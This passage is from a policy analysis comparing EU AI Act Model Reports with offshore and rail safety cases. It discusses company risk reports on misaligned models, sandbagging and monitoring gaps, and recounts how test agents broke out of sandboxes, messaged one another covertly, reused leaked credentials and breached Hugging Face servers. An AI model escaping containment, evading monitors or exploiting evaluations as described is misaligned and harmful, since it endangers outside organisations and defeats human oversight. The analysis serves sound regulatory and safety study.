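In the example, the provider would defend the fourth claim mainly in its Framework, where it sets and justifies its criteria. Anyone checking the argument needs both documents, but the public may see only summaries of them.

Railway engineers also spread one argument over several documents, but they have to check each station against the conditions in the product case. Commitment 7 lets a provider refer to documents it has already sent to the AI Office, but no rule requires it to list the assumptions behind its criteria and check each new model against them. For instance, tiers based on hacking tasks done by one model working alone may not suit a model that customers run in teams of hundreds.

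The provider also chooses the criteria. According to Feakins and colleagues, safety engineering requires regulators, users and developers all to have a say in how much residual risk (the risk that remains after protections) to tolerate. Martino Lena accepts that the Code makes providers justify their criteria, but objects that it lets them decide what counts as an adequate justification and how much to justify. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points in a model's life at which a provider has to make a value judgement. Providers would record their decisions against the same list, but would still make those decisions themselves.

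The same discretion affects the evidence. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, finds that providers' biological tests are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps people with dangerous biology, and a specified response for each capability threshold. Both would make the fourth claim easier to check, because readers could see whether one company accepts a result that another treats as alarming.

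A company can also rewrite its criteria. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, used to commit it to pausing development and deployment if it could not add adequate protections before a model reached the next level. Anthropic released a substantially different version on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's main justification was that it would fall behind if it slowed down to add protections while other developers did not. That may be a sound reason, but it does not show that any model is safer.

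Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is not necessarily the Framework that the company sends to the AI Office. Anthropic writes in it that the policy may serve some regulatory requirements but was not designed to be comprehensive. If a provider changed its Framework in this way, the AI Office could ask whether the new criteria still ensure that the risks are acceptable.

### The missing link to the Framework

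The third claim in the example, that staff respond to alerts in time, is about the company. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 contain no equivalent of the offshore duty to demonstrate that such arrangements are adequate. The AI Office also does not automatically receive the provider's assessment of its own Framework.

Other parts of the Code narrow the gap. Under Measure 1.2, as reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online copy of the text, providers describe in their Model Reports the processes and measures they have implemented. The AI Office should therefore learn from a Model Report how the provider handles alerts. But a provider can accurately describe a team that reviews alerts within two days without showing that two days is fast enough for a model that can complete an attack in an hour.

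Measure 7.3 also requires the provider to explain how each safety mitigation meets the Code's standard and what its limitations are. If the provider counts the monitoring as a mitigation, it has to justify the monitoring, but not the training of the people who read the alerts, and it does not have to show that they have the authority to suspend a customer's account.

One of the Code's opening recitals, under which every measure should be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, could support a stricter reading. The AI Office could reasonably argue that a justification is not "detailed" if it relies on a response team without showing that the team can cope with the particular model. The same argument applies to any process on which the provider's conclusion depends. It would be hard to extend it to a duty to demonstrate that the whole Framework is adequate,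 as offshore law requires for the whole management system.

The AI Office can also ask for more information. Under Measure 10.1, providers keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in their risk management so that they can show on request that they have followed the Code. But an official has to suspect a problem before asking about it, whereas the operator of an offshore platform must demonstrate safety without being asked.

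It would be too strict to object that a Model Report does not prove that staff have followed the Framework, because an offshore safety case does not prove this either. The operator of a new platform has no record of compliance to show, so it demonstrates that its management system is adequate and that it has arrangements for auditing the system. Regulation 28 then requires the operator to follow the procedures. The Code's separate check on adherence is therefore consistent with offshore practice.

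The Code doesn't require providers to demonstrate that their Framework is adequate for each model. Under Measure 1.3, they assess whether it suits their models as a group. A provider that assesses its Framework in March and releases a very different model in July may see no grounds for an early reassessment, and it doesn't have to explain why in the Model Report.

### What safety engineers find lacking in AI safety cases

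Feakins and colleagues at the University of York examine the safety cases that AI developers and researchers have sketched since 2024, mostly for catastrophic risks. These developers and researchers justify using safety cases by pointing to their long use in other industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this reason applies only if the people who give it also adopt the methods those industries use. They did not write about the Code, but it is fair to apply the same test to a Model Report if anyone credits it with the record of offshore or rail safety cases.

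Feakins and colleagues mainly criticise the timing of safety arguments. In much of this work, a developer finishes a model, tests it, and only then argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing dangerous. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design. Firing birds into an engine is only one of many steps in showing that it is safe. For a model, the earlier decisions might include which biological texts to leave out of the training data, or whether to adopt a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to follow.

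The Code does better than these sketches in this respect. A provider has to assess risk throughout development, and its Model Report covers how it trained the model and all the safety mitigations it applied, including any filtering of training data. The provider does not have to explain why it rejected a safer design, whereas an offshore operator has to describe the alternatives in its design notification.

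Feakins and colleagues also disagree with earlier work that, in their reading, treats arguments about a company's organisation and training culture as relevant only to less capable systems. They suggest the opposite may be true, because the more capable and opaque a model is, the more its safety depends on the organisation running it. If they are right, the missing link to the Framework will matter more with each generation of models.

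They also recommend that developers keep a hazard log, which records each hazard and the actions taken against it, and name a risk owner, who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In their example, a model has learned about chemical and biological weapons from its training data. The developer cannot remove all that knowledge, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, then trains it further to reason about its safety rules before answering. The risk owner decides whether to accept the side effects of this training, such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

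The example also shows why writing out the steps is useful. Both protections consist of training, so an attacker who could retrain the model might remove both at once. A reader can spot this in a log that lists both protections against the same hazard. Measure 7.3 requires a provider to describe both protections and their limitations, but the provider could do so without discussing whether one attack would defeat both.

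### Risk reports or safety cases

Some critics think a safety case is the wrong thing to ask for. In *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposes that companies publish risk reports instead. A risk report compiles the evidence for and against catastrophic risk across a company. It covers incidents, mistakes, interviews with employees, whether the company kept its commitments, and risks it lacks the evidence to rule out. The report does not have to reach a conclusion about the level of risk.

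Greenblatt worries partly about how writing a safety case affects researchers. If they have to argue that a model is safe, they will tend to look for reasons to think so, and their employer will want a document that makes it look good. Greenblatt adds that the company very likely wouldn't stop if they failed to make a good case. A risk report does not remove the pressure to play down problems, but at least its stated purpose is to present the strongest arguments on each side.

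The main argument against this proposal, which Greenblatt also sets out, concerns the burden of proof. Evidence about AI risk is sparse, and companies can avoid looking for more. If they only have to report what they find, "there's no compelling evidence for risks" may come to be treated as permission to go ahead, whereas the same lack of evidence would count against them if they had to make a safety case.

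Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should fall on developers, but expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce bad ones, and doubts that a bad safety case would provoke strong action. Whether this prediction holds depends on whether anyone can act on a failed case. An offshore operator with an unconvincing case cannot open its platform, so the burden of proof has a practical effect. Greenblatt's prediction is more plausible where a company judges its own case.

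Other industries have had the same argument. Haddon-Cave (2017), a judge who had led the review into the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, described a long safety case that missed obvious risks. The review recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. In healthcare, Sujan and colleagues (2016) argued that safety cases might work best as a way to set out risks, rather than as a regulatory tool for demonstrating acceptable safety.

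A safety case can conclude that a system is unsafe, and Ministry of Defence guidance includes a section on what to do if that happens. Feakins and colleagues accept that Greenblatt's criticism applies to documents written to confirm a decision, but reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. Both could be right, since Feakins and colleagues are describing good practice and Greenblatt is predicting what companies will do under commercial pressure.

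The Model Report combines the two designs. Measure 7.2 requires the provider to argue for one conclusion, that the risks are acceptable, which is the task Greenblatt distrusts. But the report must also include unfavourable test results, outside reports and the conditions under which the provider's justification would fail. The provider chooses those conditions, however, so the list will not include weaknesses it has overlooked.

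Greenblatt's risk report would also cover whether the company kept its commitments and where its processes are weakest. The Code leaves most of this to the separate assessment of the Framework. Greenblatt and the York engineers disagree about safety cases, but both want the document to contain more evidence about how the company works than the Code requires in a Model Report.

### Published reports from 2025 and 2026

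The closest public equivalents of full Model Reports are companies' risk reports and system cards, which describe a model's tests and protections when it is released. Companies write these documents for other purposes, so a gap in one does not prove that the corresponding Model Report has the same gap. The documents do show how well leading companies connect evidence to conclusions when they choose the format themselves.

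Anthropic has published the most detailed examples. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, would take actions that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and one by METR, and has since made risk reports a regular part of its policy.

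#### February 2026: a clear claim with weak evidence

Anthropic published its first Risk Report under the new policy in February 2026, covering several kinds of catastrophic risk from its models. In one section, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It based this partly on an internal survey about how people used Opus 4.6.

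METR (2026) reviewed that section, drawing partly on unpublished material. It reconstructed Anthropic's argument and traced the conclusion back to the survey, but found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR found a gap in the reasoning too, because a model might speed up AI research enough to be dangerous long before it could do all the work alone.

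METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* allowed for Anthropic's planned corrections and still found the support for the conclusion inadequate.

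A model can therefore be safe enough even if the company's argument for its safety fails. Measure 7.2 requires the provider to justify its conclusion, so a Model Report with the same weaknesses could fall short of the Code even if the model never harmed anybody. Safety cases work the same way, since an operator that reaches the right conclusion by luck has not shown that its system is safe.

#### GPT-6 Astra: judgements inside the evidence

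According to Martino Lena, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra counts refusals in capability tests as successes. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal could mean that the model was either unable or unwilling to do the task. Counting refusals as successes may overstate the model's capabilities, which is the cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it. Martino Lena objects, however, that OpenAI did not present this in the card as a judgement about which error is worse.

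OpenAI also reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, treating the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and stated that it would accept no further decline in its ability to monitor the reasoning. A reader can find the evidence and the decision, but it is harder to trace why OpenAI considered this much decline acceptable and any more unacceptable. Measure 7.2 requires that justification, and more test results would not provide it.

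#### August 2026: numbered claims

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report runs to 186 pages and covers the period up to 15 July. Its treatment of misalignment comes closest to the form of a safety case. Anthropic describes eight ways in which a misaligned model might contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers, and then defends eight numbered claims about its two most capable models at the time. The first is that these models are unlikely to be able to plan or act against the company without its monitoring picking up signs of it. The other seven are:

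| Claim | Anthropic's conclusion | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The misalignment it has already seen would cause little catastrophic harm | The models seemed to be trying to do well at their tasks, with no sign of hidden aims |
| 3 | Severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely | None seen in earlier models trained in similar ways |
| 4 | Severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations would probably cause little harm | A weaker version of the evidence for Claim 3, and limits on what the models can do |
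| 5 | Anthropic would probably stop harm from the kinds in Claims 2 and 4 | A model would probably try several times, and monitoring would catch at least one attempt |
| 6 | Anthropic would be somewhat likely to stop harm from the kind in Claim 3 | Little, so the argument relies mainly on Claim 3 |
| 7 | The eight routes to catastrophe are a sufficient list | Anthropic's own search for other routes |
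| 8 | The risk of somebody deliberately planting misalignment is low | The difficulty of evading checks, and a lack of motive |

This layout lets a reader find the weak points quickly. Claims 3 and 4 depend heavily on Anthropic not having seen severe misalignment, which is good evidence only if the models could not have hidden it. If Claim 1 is wrong, both lose much of their support. Claim 7 is also weak, because it relies on the company's own list of routes to catastrophe, which leaves out any the company failed to imagine.

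Anthropic also acknowledged gaps in its evidence, saying that deliberate underperformance is hard to detect and that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of one cybersecurity incident involving its model Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company raised its overall rating for this risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

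Anthropic repeated the new rating in a later system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and referred readers to the August report for the reason. Readers have to decide whether reasoning about the models of mid-July still holds for these newer ones, which Anthropic describes as the strongest at hacking it has released.

#### Lapses in the company's own processes

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Alignment Risk Update*, a report on a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. The report presents a threat model, then a method of assessment, and then evidence about the model's training and capabilities, such as its ability to keep secrets. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than for earlier models.

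Anthropic also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think they posed significant safety risks for a model this capable, but considered the same standard of rigour insufficient for more capable future models. This is close to the judgement that regulation 16 requires offshore, because Anthropic assessed whether its processes were good enough for a particular model. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 do not expressly require that assessment.

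The August report contained a more serious disclosure. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for eleven months of exchanges with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Zvi's commentary on the report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose. The disclosure supports Greenblatt's view that a report on the whole company can include information that an argument for one model might omit.

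A list of protections is not enough, because a protection can be in place but not active when it is needed. The Piper Alpha oil platform had automatic fire pumps, but they were on manual control. GovAI found that providers' biological tests concentrate on the standard version sold to outside customers and cover other kinds of access less consistently. A provider could describe its filters accurately in a Model Report, test them on the public version and count them as protection, while contractors used the model without them.

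## The view that a model is not like an installation

An oil platform is a single installation in one place, run by one company. Many copies of a model run at once, often inside products that other companies build and change. Conditions can differ even within one company. For eleven months Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for contractors, so an argument that relied on the filters would not have covered the contractors' use. If nothing in AI corresponds to an installation, a Model Report cannot be a safety case in the offshore sense, however well the provider argues it. But these differences weaken the comparison with a platform more than the comparison with a type of signalling computer that railways install at many stations.

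### What the Code counts as one model

In the Code's glossary, Samwald and colleagues use "model" to cover many versions, which may differ in purpose, tools or protections. When a provider assesses a risk, it generally has to consider all the versions that together create that risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no protections, and versions that many people use. One Model Report may therefore cover a public chatbot, a programming assistant and a version with few or no protections, available only to the provider's testers.

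In offshore terms, this is closer to a design that a company has used to build several platforms, each fitted out differently. British law allows one safety case to cover several production platforms if the regulator approves. The operator can list all of those platforms, but a model provider can list only the versions of the model it makes itself.

Customers also change models, for instance by training them further on their own data. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, discusses the point at which a company that modifies a model becomes a provider itself. Below that point, nobody has to write a Model Report for the modified version, and the original provider has to allow for such changes in advance.

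### Unknown surroundings

A platform operator states in its safety case how many people can be on board and describes the weather, sea and seabed. A provider usually cannot describe a model's surroundings as precisely. Freshfields, another law firm, lists the European Commission's examples of placing a model on the market, which include offering it as an online service, putting it in a public repository, copying it onto a customer's own computers and building it into a chatbot. In several of these cases, someone other than the provider decides what to connect the model to.

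The Code applies to models, not to AI systems, which are the finished products that contain them. But providers should take into account, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software around the model and the computing power available to it. Measure 7.3 therefore requires them to explain their assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other products. Measure 10.1 also requires a detailed description of how the model fits into AI systems, but only as far as the provider knows.

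A provider might assume that its customers' agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) will ask a person before running commands on an outside computer. If one customer finds the questions annoying and turns them off, the assumption becomes false for that customer, and the provider may learn this only from an incident report or an online complaint. On a platform, anyone who turned off an alarm would be one of the operator's own staff or contractors, working under its management system.

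The people at risk from a model are also harder to identify. Much of an offshore safety case concerns the people on board, whom the operator can count, train and evacuate. Most people harmed by a large cyberattack would have no connection with the model used in it. The contrast is not absolute, because an oil spill can harm people far from a platform, and offshore law covers major environmental damage.

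### Changes every few weeks

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. A provider can therefore keep improving the same model. Most evaluations should take at least 20 business days, so a provider that deliberately made a material change every month would be testing almost continuously.

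The provider can reuse any earlier work that is still appropriate, which will often shorten the task. It can also decide that a change is not material. An offshore operator is tempted to decide this too, but a provider that updates its model monthly faces that temptation twelve times a year. Modern trains have a similar problem because their software may need monthly updates. The pace of change is therefore a reason to doubt the comparison with an offshore platform, but it does not distinguish AI from every industry that uses safety cases.

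### Attackers, and models that exploit their tests

Unlike corrosion on a platform, people who want to misuse a model deliberately look for its weaknesses, and they can publish what they find. Measure 5.1 therefore requires protections that are robust against attempts to get round them, such as jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules) or retraining the model to remove its refusals.

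This affects what counts as evidence. A rate of one dangerous answer per million prompts would be reassuring if people chose prompts at random, but an attacker who finds the one prompt can use it every time, on every copy of the model that has the same weakness. Rail engineers have a comparable difficulty with software mistakes, which they address by controlling how developers design and test the software. This approach is useful for AI too, but it does not show how hard attackers will try. The Code lists the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the possible sources of risk.

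The model can also interfere with the evidence. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. A valve behaves the same way whether or not an engineer is testing it, but a model may not, so a provider has to consider whether a good result reflects what the model will do after release.

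### Copies that nobody can recall

A provider that runs a model only on its own computers can switch it off. Some providers instead publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download and run the model. Measure 4.2 lists withdrawing or recalling a model as a possible response to an unacceptable risk. Withdrawing published weights may stop further downloads from the provider, but it does not remove the copies people already have.

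A Model Report for such a model must still state the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, the provider can revise the report but cannot update existing copies of the model to match. The provider therefore needs a larger safety margin at the start and has to assume that somebody will remove the protections. It can reduce the danger by withholding the weights at first and widening access gradually as evidence comes in, as Measure 5.1 suggests.

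The operator of an offshore platform can stop production. A manufacturer cannot switch off all the railway signalling computers it has sold, but it can usually trace the railways that bought them, and each railway has its own safety duties. People who download a model may be anonymous and have no such duties under the Code.

Publishing a model's weights can change what other companies have to do. A model is exempt from the Code's security commitment if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because stealing the weaker model would give an attacker little that was not already available. But an offshore operator keeps its duties even if another company's platform is more dangerous.

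### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software weaknesses. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents could reach an internal service for installing software, and they exploited flaws in it to leave messages for one another and connect to the internet. Some then looked for solutions on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

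A group of 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shared them. The next day, agents used the credentials and further flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

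Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and announced its involvement on 21 July.

#### Which models took part

Two models took part in the break-in. An internal research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1 did most of it. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes a test, separate from the break-in, in which a model from the same family as Astra created an administrator credential from key material that earlier agents had left behind.

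OpenAI (2026) at first called the internal model "pre-release", then clarified on 28 July that it had never intended to release the model publicly. It added that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part, which implies that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call the break-in the first known autonomous cyber incident by systems not yet available to the public. That description fits the internal model, but it fits GPT-5.6 Sol only in the sense that OpenAI tested a version with reduced refusals that customers could not use.

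#### Whether the rules covered both models

Assuming that OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU, the version it tested fairly clearly counts as part of the model on sale, because under the Code's glossary a model includes versions with few or no protections.

It is harder to tell whether the Act covers the internal model. The Next Web argues that the duties in Article 55 apply once a model is placed on the market, and this one never was. Article 3 of the AI Act defines general-purpose models to exclude those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and OpenAI had called this model a research prototype. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. That exemption, in Article 2(8), does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. But OpenAI had meant to run a closed test,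 and it is unclear whether an accidental escape makes it a real-world one.

However, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission said the obligations apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as part of one model. OpenAI describes the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but this does not establish whether the two came from the same run. If they did, the internal model was arguably another version of a model already on the market.

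The Act can also apply to models that a company uses only internally. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models kept in-house are out of scope, and Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out four readings of Article 2 that would bring such models into scope. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* explains that purely internal use is exempt provided that the company's products and services don't depend on the model and the model doesn't affect individuals' rights.

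A model that breaks into another organisation and takes private data could fail the condition on individuals' rights. But a company might then not discover that the law covered its model until the model had harmed somebody, too late for any assessment. The Commission's reading avoids this problem and suits the purpose of the rules better, but the exclusions for research make the opposite reading plausible. Soares quotes the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori, who sees no clear consensus and describes the Act as "product legislation".

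#### Which duties applied

| Duty under the Code | GPT-5.6 Sol | Internal model |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks during development | Yes | Disputed |
| Write a Model Report | Yes, before release | No, unless it was a version of a model on the market |
| Report a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, within five days | Disputed |
| Update the Model Report after a serious incident | Yes, if the incident materially undermined the justification | No separate report to update |
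| Reassess the Framework | Yes, if the incident materially undermined it | Possibly, since incidents involving a "similar model" also count |

The five days in Measure 9.3 start when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. If that was 20 July, OpenAI had until 25 July to send the AI Office an initial report. It would then have to send an update at least every four weeks until it resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

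Bastians and Herbosch (2026) say in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office. They consider this incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. The duty to report is easier to establish here because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. If the internal model had acted alone, Hugging Face would have suffered much the same damage, but OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting it.

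OpenAI's other incidents show that it can also be unclear how serious an incident is. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software, and noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI did file a formal report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki to exchange messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

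The duty to update the Model Report for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on whether the break-in materially undermined OpenAI's reasons for accepting the model's risks. OpenAI could argue that its customers use the model with protections that were missing from the test. In a later evaluation, it found that a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. This is good evidence about ChatGPT but weaker evidence about products in which customers supply their own software and instructions. The Code also gives a serious incident as an example of a reason to update, so OpenAI would have found it hard to justify leaving the report unchanged.

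The case for reassessing the Framework is stronger. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team had also seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant this was.

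These were weaknesses in how OpenAI ran its tests, and it responded with company-wide rules. It now requires this monitoring for training and tests in which a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Such rules belong in a Framework, which must take into account the models a provider is developing and using as well as those it sells. This company-wide document can therefore cover an internal model that does not need a Model Report.

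The AI Office is now examining such arrangements. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin, the AI Office asked in its first requests for information, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

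### Assessment before release

The Code already requires a provider to test a model and decide whether its risks are acceptable while developing it. If the Commission is right about when these duties begin, OpenAI had to assess its internal model before the break-in. But OpenAI did not have to send the AI Office a report on the model, because Commitment 7 requires one only for a model that the provider is about to place on the market.

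A provider could use a single report for several linked models to explain how an internal model helps to train or monitor the one it sells. However, a combined report is optional, and the provider does not need one for an internal model that has little to do with its products.

Offshore law, by contrast, requires an operator to have an accepted safety case before operation begins, whether or not it has sold any oil or gas. The duty depends on when the danger arises. A similar rule for AI would require a report before a company first lets a model with dangerous hacking abilities use tools, even in a test. Arnold and Llerena make a related argument that American transparency laws should focus less on deployment and more on models that companies keep to themselves.

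The EU could require a report before a risky internal test without first deciding whether a model resembles an installation, so this difference does not come from the nature of models.

### Mobile drilling rigs

A model is more like a drilling rig than a fixed platform. A rig does different work at different sites, and its safety case has to cover every operation it can perform. A provider likewise has to consider what a model can do, including uses the provider does not advertise.

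The parallel fails when the provider tries to list those operations. A rig's equipment limits what it can do, and its designers chose that equipment for known purposes. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only by testing it, which is why Measure 3.2 requires open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour. OpenAI trains some models to work in groups, but it had not enabled communication between many of the agents that found ways to exchange messages.

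The regulator also hears about a rig's later work. The well operator notifies it before each well, and the regulator can object. Under the Code, a company that connects a model to a power station's computers does not have to notify the AI Office, and the model's provider may not know about the connection either.

### The three rail levels applied to a model

Rail engineers can divide a safety argument into three levels, covering a product, a type of use and a single installation. A base model resembles the product because a provider develops it once and many customers use it. The table applies the rail standard's three levels to AI by analogy, but the Code contains no such division.

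| Rail level | AI counterpart | Example from the break-in | Argument required by the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic product | A trained model | GPT-5.6 Sol | The provider's Model Report |
| Generic application | The model with tools, instructions and protections for one type of use | ChatGPT, or a hacking test with reduced refusals | Partly in the Model Report |
| Specific application | One deployment in particular surroundings | That test, connected to OpenAI's package service | None as a separate document |

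The levels show why the same model can need a separate safety argument when it is used differently, which a comparison with one platform would miss. The agents ran on the same GPT-5.6 Sol that customers used, but with fewer protections and in a different environment. If OpenAI had written a product case that relied on its usual system prompt and monitoring, both would have been application conditions. The team running ExploitGym could not have met those conditions, so it would have needed a separate argument that its sandbox could contain the agents.

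That argument might still have failed, because the agents got out of the sandbox through flaws that nobody knew about, even though OpenAI had tested it. But to make the argument, the team would have had to examine the package service's connection to the internet, which agents had already exploited in May. Having to argue that a particular test is safe gives a team a reason to look for that kind of evidence.

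The biggest weakness in the parallel is that most customers have no duty to complete the lower levels. A railway has to show that each station meets the conditions in the manufacturer's safety case, but the Code does not require a company that builds an agent on somebody else's model to show that it meets the provider's assumptions. The Code recognises the importance of cooperation with such companies, and the provider can put conditions in its contracts, but both are weaker than a legal duty to produce evidence for each deployment.

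The second problem is that copies of a model can affect one another. Signalling computers at two stations may share a software fault, but they do not plan together. OpenAI's agents pooled discoveries and divided up the work, so a sound argument for each sandbox separately would not have covered all of them together. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* criticises the Commission's draft guidance on reporting incidents under Article 73 for focusing on failures with a single agent and a single cause. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, but a Model Report could have the same gap if the provider tested only one agent at a time.

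### Relying on an earlier model

The "similarly safe or safer model" rule in Appendix 2 resembles railways' use of reference systems, though the reference model does not need a record of safe use. A provider compares the models separately for each risk, so a new model may qualify for biological risk but not for cyber offence.

The reference can be another company's model if the provider has everything it would need to assess that model fully, including the weights. A downloadable model could qualify, but only if the provider also knew enough about its design, abilities and protections.

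The break-in shows where the comparison could go wrong. Suppose a provider develops a model that scores the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on hacking tests but is more inclined to exchange messages with other agents. The scores would not reveal this difference. The rule also covers differences in a model's tendencies, but only those the provider knows about. OpenAI found that severe forms of unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to its internal model, but it found this while investigating the break-in.

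Small increases in capability can also add up. Appendix 2 lets a provider disregard a minor increase if it does not materially raise the risk. A model with such an increase can later serve as the reference for the next one, once it meets the conditions for a reference model. After ten such steps, the latest model could be much more capable than the first. When a railway decides whether a change is significant, it must add up recent changes to the same system, but Appendix 2 has no equivalent requirement. The provider must still check each model against the tiers in its Framework, which would stop the accumulation at the next tier, but a single tier can be wide enough to contain all ten steps.

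## Who checks the documents, and who can stop a release

The provider decides whether a new model can rely on an older model's assessment and whether to release the new model. The AI Office receives the Model Report, but the provider does not need the Office's approval. A Model Report is therefore not a safety case in the sense used in offshore law. Its argument can still be sound, so the absence of an approval step matters mainly when the argument is bad.

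### Three gates

| | Offshore | Main-line rail | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to go ahead | The regulator | The regulator for the company, and usually the company itself for a change | The provider |
| What the regulator approves | The safety case for an installation | The company's management system and how it will operate safely | Nothing |
| When the regulator gets the document | Six months before a new platform operates | Before it issues the certificate or authorisation | By release, or up to 15 business days later |
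| If the regulator does nothing | The platform stays closed | The company cannot start running trains | The model goes on sale |

The last row is the most important because it shows what happens when a regulator is slow or undecided: an offshore company has to wait, whereas under the Code the public bears the risk until the AI Office decides.

#### What acceptance means

Inspectors accept an offshore safety case without first verifying what the company has written. *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, HSE's guidance on the rules that the 2015 Regulations replaced, tells inspectors that acceptance "does not mean that the installation is safe", only that the document contains the required information and makes a reasoned case. To "demonstrate" something is to show it, not to prove it, and inspectors should use professional judgement instead of extensive scrutiny. Because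 they rely on the company's account, HSE treats a deliberately misleading case as a serious offence.

HSE gives inspectors four grounds for finding a demonstration deficient:

- the management system is unlikely to ensure that the company complies with the law
- the audit arrangements are unlikely to work
- the company has identified hazards or assessed risks so poorly that its decisions are probably unsound
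- the company could reasonably do more to reduce the risk.

An official at the AI Office could ask much the same questions about a Model Report. The fourth ground would be the hardest to apply there. If a provider meets its own acceptance criteria but leaves out a cheap extra protection, the official would have to argue that the criteria were inadequate, whereas an offshore inspector can refuse the case because the protection is reasonably practicable.

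Operating an installation without an accepted safety case is an offence. Inspectors normally start with an improvement notice, which orders the company to correct the breach, but HSE tells them to consider prosecution as well.

### What the AI Office can do after release

Suppose a provider sells a model for use in teams of agents, and an official reading the Model Report notices that testers tried only one agent at a time. The AI Act gives the Commission, acting through the AI Office, several ways to respond.

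1. Under Article 91, it can demand the provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Here it might ask for any tests of agents working together.
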